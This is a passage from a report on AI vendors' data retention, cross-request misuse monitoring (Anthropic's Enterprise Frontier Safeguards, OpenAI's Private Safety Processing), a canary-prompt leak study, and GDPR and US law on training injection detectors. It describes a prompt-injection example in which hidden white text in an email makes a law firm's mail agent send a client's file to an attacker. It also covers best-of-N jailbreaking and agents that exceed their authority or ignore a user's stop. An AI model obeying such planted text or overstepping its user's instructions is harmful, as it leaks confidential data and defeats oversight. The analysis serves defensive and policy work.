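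1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Anyone who compared the 300 near-copies would recognize the attack, but a classifier that checks each one separately may not flag the one that succeeds.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example in which the requests differ. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for a break-in.

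Under ZDR, a vendor that keeps classifier results could still notice that one account had set off 299 alarms in an hour. But it couldn't compare messages that set off no alarm, or run a better classifier on last week's traffic.

Detecting indirect injections depends less on comparing requests, since one request often contains both the hidden instruction and the task it interferes with. A detector that recognizes the injection can stop it without storing anything. Zero data retention is a bigger problem when the detector misses the injection, because the vendor can't search past requests for it.

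### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and outputs from its "Mythos-class" models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The first of these models were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards for general release. Anthropic has since extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

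According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the change affected only organizations with ZDR. They could keep ZDR on older models or set up a separate workspace with storage turned on for the new models. If they used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored data stayed with the cloud company.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one in certain cases, such as after an automated system had flagged it, and each access went into a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

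Anthropic argued that some attackers can be detected only across many requests, citing state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, as well as best-of-N jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the theft of business customers' login credentials. A thief's requests come from a legitimate account, so the vendor has to know that account's normal traffic to spot them. The customer is a victim of credential theft, as it is of indirect injection.

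In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company commercially, especially if competitors didn't follow. But it called storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests."

Later evidence supports the claim that serious misuse can spread over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a September threat report from Anthropic about an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. But one operation can't show how many attacks 30 days of storage would catch that scanning would miss, and Anthropic gives no figure in its two explanations of the rule.

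### Why customers objected

Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the new models under the June rule, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), an adviser whose company works closely with Anthropic described an "almost allergic reaction" among businesses.

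Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The customers said that adding another company that stores their data takes a lot of work, because they have to notify all of their own customers and update contracts. Many were also subject to rules on who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material. The customers accepted that a person should check alerts, but wanted one of their own employees to do it.

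Better security at Anthropic would not easily answer that last objection for a law firm, because a reviewer who follows every procedure and leaves a complete audit trail has still read a client's privileged correspondence.

Other critics worried more about losing business knowledge. In July, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and Palantir CEO Alex Karp warned companies that relying on models from the leading AI labs put their intellectual property at risk. Microsoft and Palantir sell their own AI products, so the warning also served their interests. Forlini reports that many data security experts think a vendor could learn how its customers operate without training directly on their data.

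Anthropic replied that it hadn't introduced the rule in order to train on business data. It wrote that it had never trained on such data without explicit permission and never would.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and that its own existing ZDR safeguards examined each interaction separately. But it disagreed that the vendor therefore had to hold readable content. It argued that such requirements conflict with many organizations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

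The new system adds a second stage to the scan that OpenAI already runs on each request. The customer's prompts and the model's responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated software then checks related interactions together for patterns of misuse.

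When the software finds one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its employees can't open the content. The customer investigates using its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material to appeal or to help investigate confirmed abuse.

This lets OpenAI act against a customer that is itself the attacker. However, OpenAI may have to suspend an account without seeing what happened, and a customer that disputes the suspension may have to disclose confidential text to prove it was wrong.

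### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, along with Fable 5.1. The Stack noted that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but could keep it in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies.

EFS keeps the existing scan of individual requests. The prompts and responses then go to the customer's cloud storage, and according to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who has access, and logs each access. The monitoring software can read the data only if the customer lets it use those keys.

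The software examines a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic runs it on its own platform, and the cloud provider runs it on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service. If the software detects a possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into the systems it uses for other security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so an investigator has to open the stored conversation to find out what happened.

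Nobody at Anthropic needs to review the alert. Instead, the customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The big banks that helped design EFS have security departments for this. A small law firm may have one IT manager to review the alerts, most of which could be false if misuse is rare.

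Anthropic offers storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer doesn't automatically get all three protections. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of them, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfers.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text afterwards | Who may read it | What the vendor learns | Training on the text |
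|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Nobody at the vendor, with exceptions | Nobody at the vendor, with exceptions | Safety signals, such as classifier results | Normally no copy to train on |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud host | Approved reviewers in certain cases | What its software and reviewers find | Contract requires the customer's permission |
| EFS with all options on | The customer | The customer's staff | Not specified in the announcement | No models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec |
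| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | Category and severity of alerts | Only if the customer opts in |

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime, and later on 5.2. Anthropic says the offer is temporary, covers a customer's own internal business applications, and may be withdrawn, including for misuse. A law firm that buys its mail agent from a software vendor would need the vendor to have agreed terms with Anthropic. Customers outside the arrangement must still accept 30 days' storage to use the newest models.

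The temporary offer is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's August argument that storage was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Less than a month later, the company was prepared to do without it for some customers. Anthropic may have considered those customers unlikely to misuse the models, but vetting doesn't help against somebody who steals a trusted customer's login. Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation, given the reaction to the June rule and OpenAI's competing offer.

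Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS had entered public beta by November 24. The beta covers Anthropic's developer platform (including the version on Amazon's cloud), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft's platform is due to follow. Organizations still have to meet Anthropic's eligibility requirements.

### What the companies haven't explained

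OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how its software can read text that its employees can't decrypt. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that technical details weren't public at the time of the preview. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, when it planned to begin the rollout.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, suggests an answer. It discusses confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. With both, a customer could release its key only to a monitoring program it had approved. The talk's abstract doesn't state that Private Safety Processing works this way.

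Tetali also lists unsolved problems with such designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates matter for injection defenses because attackers change their methods, so the vendor has to keep improving its detector. Each new version reads the customer's confidential text, and somebody has to verify that it does only what the vendor promises.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a comparable mechanism or give the length of the monitoring window. Neither company's announcement includes a false alarm rate, so a customer can't estimate how many private conversations its staff would have to open for each real threat.

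It is also unclear whether the software can compare data from different customers. Anthropic writes about correlating data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI about bad actors who coordinate across accounts, but in both cases the accounts could belong to one customer or to several. This matters for injections because an attacker may send the same email to 200 law firms. Each firm would store only one copy, so a search within one firm would find no repetition.

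Under the June rule, Anthropic stored its direct customers' traffic itself and could in principle have found the copies. To find them with customer-controlled storage, the software would have to carry something, such as a digital fingerprint of the email, from one firm's data to the next. Neither announcement mentions such a step. Mail providers are better placed to notice such a campaign because they see the emails on delivery.

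### Whether the monitoring looks for injections

Neither company lists prompt injection among the threats its system looks for. Anthropic's examples are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. OpenAI's include people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or disguise threats as routine research. In most of these examples, the person sending the requests is the attacker.

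Both systems also monitor for agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI's example is an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. Pogorelec describes agents that exploit software vulnerabilities to break into internal databases. An agent that obeys a planted email is also acting against its user's intentions, so the monitoring might catch it by its behavior.

The law firm's agent would be harder to catch than one that breaks into a database, because lawyers ask it to email attachments every day. To recognize the theft, the software would have to detect that this lawyer had asked only for a summary. Even then, the alert might show that the agent exceeded its instructions without identifying the white text that caused it to.

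An investigator could probably find the cause, because the firm's stored copy of the agent's requests should contain the whole email, including the hidden text. Under ordinary ZDR, the email would still be in the lawyer's mailbox, but a record of the agent's steps would exist only if the firm's own software had kept one.

### Dragos's test of ZDR promises

Customers who object to storage also have a security argument, since an intruder can steal whatever a vendor keeps. An intruder who has access for an hour can copy about an hour of traffic if the vendor stores nothing, but may also be able to take the previous 30 days of traffic if the vendor stores it for that long. Attacks collected for training would be exposed for even longer, because a vendor would want to keep them for more than a month.

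In November 2026, the security firm Dragos published a test of what happens to prompts after customers send them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that the company had put canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them, in two million prompts. The test uncovered breaches at three AI providers, stolen prompts, and companies that had ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

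KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos sent canary prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The prompts contained web links and access keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each link or key appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it identified the prompt, model, route and privacy setting. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

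The largest theft involved a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request from those periods, tried some keys within hours, and made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag.

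If Dragos is right about the largest theft, that theft is weak evidence against storage, because the attacker would have obtained the same prompts from a provider that stored nothing. ZDR limits how much past traffic a thief can obtain, but it doesn't protect against a thief who is already watching the traffic.

Dragos found clearer evidence of unwanted storage at a Chinese AI lab it didn't name. The lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or no data collection. One prompt's link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people opened it there on six devices. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

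The test can't show how likely a theft from Anthropic or OpenAI would be, because Dragos hasn't named the three breached providers. Its results apply most directly to customers who reach models through intermediaries. A request can pass through several companies before it reaches a model, and each can read all of it. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, writes that a privacy flag binds only the first company in the chain. He also notes that one seller had added about 1,000 hidden tokens (word fragments) to every prompt. An intermediary that can do that could also insert a prompt injection.

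One such intermediary, OpenRouter, forwards customers' requests to many model providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (points of access to a model) from its ZDR list. Some of the removals were precautionary, and the findings didn't indicate a breach of OpenRouter itself.

According to the Chinese-language news summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR. The system saved the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has since disabled the system on the routes it identified and deleted the recorded links.

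It makes sense for an injection detector to examine links, since an attacker's email may use one to send out stolen data. But a link can itself be secret if anyone who has it can open a private document. A vendor that saves suspicious links to improve its detector would therefore break a zero data retention promise, even if it discarded the rest of the email.

Customer-controlled storage reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A thief would have to break into each customer's account separately, or compromise the monitoring software that has permission to read the accounts. A small firm may also protect its cloud account less well than Anthropic or OpenAI would protect theirs.

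### What remains available for training

When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June, it promised not to train new Claude models on the stored data. On its own, that promise would still allow Anthropic to train a safety classifier on the data, because a classifier is a separate and usually much smaller model. The stated purpose of the storage, "to support our safety work", would also allow this, since training a better classifier is safety work in the ordinary sense.

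The commercial contract's ban on training is stricter because, on a plain reading, it also covers classifiers. If so, under the June rule Anthropic had a month to search for attacks it had missed, and approved people could read some of them, but Anthropic had no right to train on what they found. It could still have used the findings to test its defenses or describe new techniques, as far as the contract's confidentiality clause allowed.

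Pogorelec reports that the information stored for EFS is not used to train models or classifiers. In the September announcement, Anthropic promises never to train on enterprise data without explicit permission, but doesn't mention classifiers separately. OpenAI likewise promises not to train its models on enterprise data unless the customer opts in. It isn't clear that a customer who sends OpenAI a conversation to appeal a decision has opted in.

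The alerts can't replace the missing text. Even if the law firm's theft set off an alarm, OpenAI would learn only that a severe case of an agent exceeding its authority had occurred. It could count such cases and notice an increase, but it couldn't learn that the instruction was in white text below an expert witness's signature, or add a harmless version of the email to its training data.

The firm, by contrast, would have all five parts of a useful training record, since its investigator could determine the label by asking the lawyer what she had wanted. That makes EFS a better source of labeled attacks than ordinary ZDR, but only for the customer. The vendor would get an example only if the firm shared it, which is unlikely for a firm that insisted on ZDR to protect its clients' correspondence. The firm could perhaps share the white text alone, after checking that it didn't name the client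 or the case.

The data vendors lose this way isn't a random sample of their traffic. Anthropic developed EFS with customers in industries including finance, healthcare, law and the public sector, and many of them hold information worth stealing. An attacker writing an injection for a specific target has good reason to choose an organization like these.

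## European data protection law applied to one injected email

A vendor and a law firm can agree to change their contract or a retention setting, but they can't waive the rights of other people whose details appear in the firm's mail. In the European Union, those rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Scanning, storing, reading and training on an email all count as processing, and each needs a justification.

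Suppose the firm is in Dublin and represents a patient who is suing a hospital. The planted email appears to come from the expert witness, a surgeon. It names the patient, describes her injury and mentions a nurse who was on duty. The hidden white text is the same as before.

The white text contains no personal data, except perhaps the attacker's address, but everything above it is personal data about three people. The GDPR therefore restricts the use of the realistic context, including the harmless sentences needed to train a detector, much more than the use of the attack text.

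### Whether the vendor acts for the firm or for itself

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The firm decided to search its mailbox for a client's case, so it is normally the controller. The vendor whose model reads the search results is its processor.

Under Article 28(3)(a), a processor may handle the data "only on documented instructions from the controller", unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The instructions can leave the processor some choice of technical methods. Article 32 also requires the processor itself to keep the data secure. Scanning the surgeon's email for hidden instructions before the agent acts on it fits easily within the processor's role.

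If a processor breaks the regulation by setting its own purposes, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing, whatever the contract calls it. It then needs its own legal ground, and regulators can penalize it for exceeding its instructions. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Controllers and Processors* that the role depends on the specific operation, so a company can be a processor for one use of some data and a controller for another. A vendor could scan the surgeon's email as the firm's processor and train on it as a controller.

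Vendors can argue that training a shared detector is still part of serving the firm. The firm hired the vendor to run a secure service, and Anthropic's data processing addendum expressly covers maintaining security. A detector is a technical means of providing that security, and it can't work without examples. The firm also benefits when the vendor trains the detector on attacks against other customers.

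But most of the benefit from this email would go to other customers. The vendor alone would select the emails and decide how long to keep them, and it would continue using the detector after the firm had left. Article 28(3)(g) requires a processor to delete or return personal data when the service ends, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent collection of attacks. A regulator would probably conclude that the vendor was training the shared detector at least partly for its own purposes. A detector trained for this firm alone, on the firm's instructions, would be much easier to defend as a service to the firm.

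The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, makes a similar distinction in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). To judge what people can reasonably expect, it suggests asking whether a use of data affects only the service the person receives or changes the service for all customers.

The firm could agree to the training, but it would then take on duties of its own. Organizations that decide on a purpose together become joint controllers and have to determine their respective responsibilities, according to the EDPB's *Data controller or data processor*. The firm might instead let the vendor reuse the email for the vendor's own purposes. In guidance from January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects the customer to check that the particular reuse is compatible with the original purpose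 and to authorize it in writing. The processor then becomes a controller for the reuse.

With consumer accounts, the vendor is usually a controller from the start, because it deals directly with the user and decides why the data is processed. It doesn't need a business customer's instructions, but it still needs a legal ground for processing the data of everyone who writes to that user.

### Whether training is compatible with the original purpose

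Article 5(1)(b) requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The firm holds the surgeon's email to conduct a lawsuit, and training a detector is a different purpose. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose when neither consent nor a specific law covers it.

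| Factor in Article 6(4) | Applied to the surgeon's email |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close if the firm wants to protect this mailbox, weaker if a vendor wants to protect all its customers |
| Context and relationship | The surgeon wrote to the firm in confidence and has no relationship with the vendor |
| Nature of the data | Health data about the client, in a lawsuit |
| Possible consequences | Slight if a detector learns only the attack, serious if strangers read the email or a model repeats it |
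| Safeguards | Encryption, replacing names, or keeping only the white text |

The firm has a good case for training its own detector on its own mail, but a poor one for passing the whole email to a vendor for general use, mainly because of the client's health data and the surgeon's confidentiality. Sending the vendor only the white text would answer most of that objection.

Even if the vendor passes this test, as a new controller it also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6(1). Consent is impractical because the client, the surgeon and the nurse would all have to give it.

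### The security argument

The most promising ground is Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that meets three tests. The controller or a third party must have a "legitimate interest", the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests or rights of the people in the data must not override it.

Network security is one of the few interests that the GDPR names. Recital 49, part of the explanatory text before the articles, recognizes it as legitimate where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". The recital mentions preventing unauthorized access and the spread of malicious code, and it includes companies that provide security technology. An injection that makes an agent send out a client's file is plainly an attack on confidentiality, although the GDPR was not written with language models in mind. The recital guides how courts read the articles but does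 not itself permit any processing.

The EDPB's opinion also helps, because its examples of interests that may be legitimate include "improving threat detection in an information system" and developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content.

A vendor could build a strong argument on this basis. The people in the email benefit from better detection, since the attacker wants the client's medical file, and the EDPB lets regulators count such benefits in the balance. The vendor could also keep only confirmed attacks, replace the names, train a separate detector and then delete the originals. An injection detector doesn't need the client's name, and the EDPB lists replacing real names with fake ones among the measures that can tip the balance, particularly when the actual content of the data doesn't matter for the training.

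### Necessity and the amount of data

The necessity test is harder for vendors to pass. The EDPB considers processing personal data unnecessary if a company could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. The alternative has to work as well, so a vendor can defend its use of customer mail by showing that training on invented attacks produces a worse detector.

Vendors have made that harder by publicizing how well the alternatives work. A regulator could cite Google's synthetic variants and Anthropic's results with simulated web content. Anthropic has also argued for learning from real browsing, which would support using real data, but it hasn't published a measurement of the difference between real and simulated content.

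The EU's Court of Justice considered a security argument in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority. It accepted network security as a legitimate interest but left the German court to check whether Facebook actually needed data from outside its own network to protect itself. It was more skeptical about product improvement. The EDPB quotes the court's view that it was "doubtful" whether that aim could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing and that users couldn't reasonably expect it. A vendor therefore has a stronger argument if it uses the surgeon's email only for security than if the same training run also makes its model a better mail assistant.

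Article 5(1)(c) also limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimization), and the EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data. In the earlier example, the vendor could easily justify keeping the nine detected attacks, but could not easily justify storing almost 10 million harmless tool outputs to recover the tenth. It could store less by keeping a small random sample, but a 1% sample would probably miss the tenth attack.

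Hard negatives raise the same difficulty. A vendor that has found an attack can cut most of the surrounding email, whereas a hard negative is valuable because it is a genuine message. The request "Please forward the signed settlement to the other side today" may not identify anyone on its own, but the rest of the conversation, which shows that the request was legitimate, usually does.

### People who never dealt with the vendor

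The surgeon knows that the firm will read his email, and he may guess that the firm uses AI software. He has much less reason to expect a company in California to train a product on his message.

Such expectations play "a key role" in the balancing test, according to the EDPB. Regulators may consider whether the data was public, where the company got it, and whether the person has any direct link with the company. The surgeon's email was private, came from somebody else's mailbox, and reached a vendor he had no dealings with. A sentence in the vendor's privacy policy wouldn't solve this. The EDPB writes that mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean people can expect it, even if they can read the policy.

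The GDPR also gives these people rights that are hard to honor here. When a company obtains personal data from a third party, Article 14 generally requires it to inform the people concerned. The EDPB reads the exception for disproportionate effort strictly. Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The nurse can't object to training she doesn't know about, but a notice from the vendor would reveal to her that her name appears in a lawyer's file.

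A vendor could wait between collecting the data and using it, or offer an unconditional opt-out. The EDPB mentions both as possible safeguards, but they work much better for account holders than for the nurse.

### Health data and other special categories

Article 9 creates the most serious obstacle in this example. It prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and several other sensitive subjects unless one of a fixed list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest isn't on the list, so a vendor could prove that training on the email is necessary for security and still have no right to do it.

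Article 9(2)(f) gives the firm an exception for processing that is necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, so the firm may keep the description of its client's injury, and the vendor may process it on the firm's behalf. The exception doesn't cover building a product for other customers, because that isn't necessary for her claim. The remaining exceptions also fit poorly, because she hasn't made the information public and explicit consent would have to come from her, not from the firm.

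Removing the sensitive emails before training would help, but the vendor has to do it early. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling on mixed data that a company collects in bulk and can't separate at the time. If the set contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies, the prohibition covers processing the whole set. A vendor that stored a day's flagged emails to sort later would risk violating the prohibition before training began. At a firm that sues hospitals, a filter that reliably excluded health data would also exclude much of the useful mail.

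### What a model may retain

A model trained on the email remains after the vendor deletes the email, and the model itself may contain personal data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board about this in September 2024. In an opinion adopted that December, the board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that national authorities should judge each model separately.

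A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model's weights.

An injection detector has a better chance of passing than the agent's main model. The detector returns a label or score, so a user can't ask it to recite the surgeon's email, while the main model writes text and might reproduce a memorable passage. But an outsider may still be able to infer from the detector's scores whether a particular email was in the training set, an attack called membership inference. The EDPB lists resistance to such attacks among the things regulators should check, and it expects closer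 testing of a public model than of one only employees can use. A company that can't document its protections may breach its duty to demonstrate compliance.

If a vendor trains a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the part of the data it processed unlawfully. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the vendor to delete the whole dataset or even the model. The measure must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would repair the damage. This gives a vendor another reason to confine customer emails to a small, separate detector, which it could retrain far more cheaply than its main model.

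What happens to later use of the model depends on whether it still holds personal data:

- If it does and the same vendor uses it, the unlawful training counts against the vendor when regulators assess whether the later use is lawful.
- If another company deploys the model as a controller, that company should have made an appropriate check of the model's origins. It can't easily plead ignorance after a court or regulator has found an infringement.
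- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use.

The last outcome might let a vendor break the rules during training and keep the resulting detector. The EDPB limits this risk, because the vendor has to prove anonymity and regulators can still act against the original training. National law may go further. Italy's data protection code, for instance, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

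### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would recognize the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

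The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first rejected the article and then revived it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the rejection in April 2026. Agence Europe also noted that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had favored the article with added safeguards. By September, the Council's draft mentioned the legitimate interest only in a recital. Industry groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this didn't give businesses enough certainty.

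The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The provision is back among the articles, now as Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

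Supporters and critics disagree about how much the article would change. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), welcomes the Commission's version because it removes legal uncertainty. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's version would make processing for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards the Council mentions already apply. KIberblick reads the text more narrowly in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), arguing that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), on which the new article relies. noyb is correct that the right to object already covers training based on legitimate interests, but if the balancing test remains, "automatically lawful" seems an overstatement.

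For injection detectors, Article 88bis would mostly confirm what vendors can already argue, since the EDPB already lists threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest. The article would strengthen their case on the easiest of the three steps, but they would still have to show that customer emails are necessary for a good detector. A processor with a legal ground must also still follow its customer's instructions.

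The proposed exception for sensitive data could matter more. KIberblick reports that health data could remain in a training set if the company had collected it only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This might help a vendor whose large collection contained an occasional medical detail, but it would help less with mail from a firm that sues hospitals, where medical details are bound to appear.

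The final law may also include a special rule for AI conversations. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft that excluded data collected through "prompts" from the exception. Tool output is technically part of the model's prompt, so a similar clause in the final law could exclude the surgeon's email from the exception.

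The Council also wants to clarify the status of pseudonymized data, in which codes or false names replace direct identifiers. According to KIberblick, the Council's text wouldn't count such data as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind it. A separate security company that received pseudonymized emails might benefit. Anyone who processes data on a customer's behalf would remain subject to the GDPR, so the law firm's vendor couldn't rely on this rule while acting as the firm's processor.

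### What the law forbids and what only contracts exclude

Anthropic's business contract bans training on customer content without the customer's permission, whether or not the content identifies anyone. The GDPR allows some of the training that the contract bans, and it forbids some training even if the customer agrees to it.

| What the vendor does with the email | GDPR | Anthropic's business contract |
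|---|---|---|
| Scans it before the agent acts | Permitted as a service to the firm | Permitted |
| Stores it to investigate the firm's incident | Permitted on the firm's instructions | Permitted, though ZDR normally rules it out |
| Trains a detector for this firm alone | Generally permitted on the firm's instructions | Needs the firm's permission |
| Trains a shared detector on the white text alone | Largely unrestricted if the text identifies nobody | Needs the firm's permission |
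| Trains a shared detector on a whole email without sensitive data | Uncertain; depends mainly on necessity and expectations | Needs the firm's permission |
| Trains a shared detector on the description of the client's injury | Forbidden unless an Article 9 exception applies | Needs the firm's permission, which wouldn't lift the legal ban |

The white text is the clearest case in which the contract is stricter than the law. Cutting it out of the email is processing, so the vendor needs the firm's authorization or its own legal ground. That step is brief, however, and reduces the personal data involved. After that, the GDPR places few limits on using a sentence such as "send the client's file to this address", provided the address doesn't identify a person. The firm could permit this use with one clause in its contract, without exposing its client.

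If the lawyer pastes the whole email into a conversation and sends that conversation to Anthropic as feedback, she may lift the contractual ban on training. But she hasn't given her client's explicit consent to the use of the medical details, and she can't give it on her own authority.

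## United States law: Ambriz v. Google, health records and court orders

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Wiretap statutes, health privacy rules and state consumer law each cover part of what an agent reads, and courts can order a vendor to keep or hand over whatever it has stored. Under California's wiretap law, a vendor can face a lawsuit partly because its terms reserve a right to use conversations, even if it never exercises that right.

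### What the court decided in Ambriz

Misael Ambriz sued Google in October 2023 over a call to Verizon's customer service (*Ambriz v. Google, LLC*). Verizon used Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which can answer callers with a virtual agent or help a human agent by transcribing the call and suggesting replies. Ambriz claimed that Google had listened in without his consent. The federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and people who had called other companies joined the suit.

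The suit relies on section 631(a) of the California Penal Code, part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). It prohibits tapping a phone line, reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, and using information obtained in either way. A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so Google's liability depended on whether it was an outsider or a tool Verizon used.

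The Northern District of California's *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025) explains that California's courts made that distinction long before AI. In 1975, a court held that a man who taped his own phone call hadn't violated the law. In 1985, the state's supreme court held that someone who secretly listened to a woman's call with her ex-husband, at the woman's request, could have violated it. An AI vendor resembles the tape recorder if it only serves its customer, but is more like the secret listener if it has its own use for the conversation.

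Federal judges disagree about whether a plaintiff must allege that the vendor used the conversation for its own purposes (the "extension test") or only that it could (the "capability test").

On February 10, 2025, Judge Rita Lin adopted the capability test and let the case proceed. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), she reasoned that Section 631(a) already has a separate clause about using information, so it would be wrong to read a use requirement into the other clauses. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business client gave permission. Lin inferred from this that Google had the capability, "regardless of whether it actually makes use of that data," as quoted in FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*.

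On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google trained on anyone's calls or broke the law.

The case is still at that stage, now with a third amended complaint, which Google asked the court to dismiss in June 2026. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reported Google's argument that Verizon, Home Depot and the other businesses had told callers about outside service providers, in disclosures that Google requires. According to MLex, the plaintiffs answered in August that Google can't rely on its customers' policies for consent, and Google filed its reply on September 10, which left the motion for the judge to decide.

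### How other courts differ

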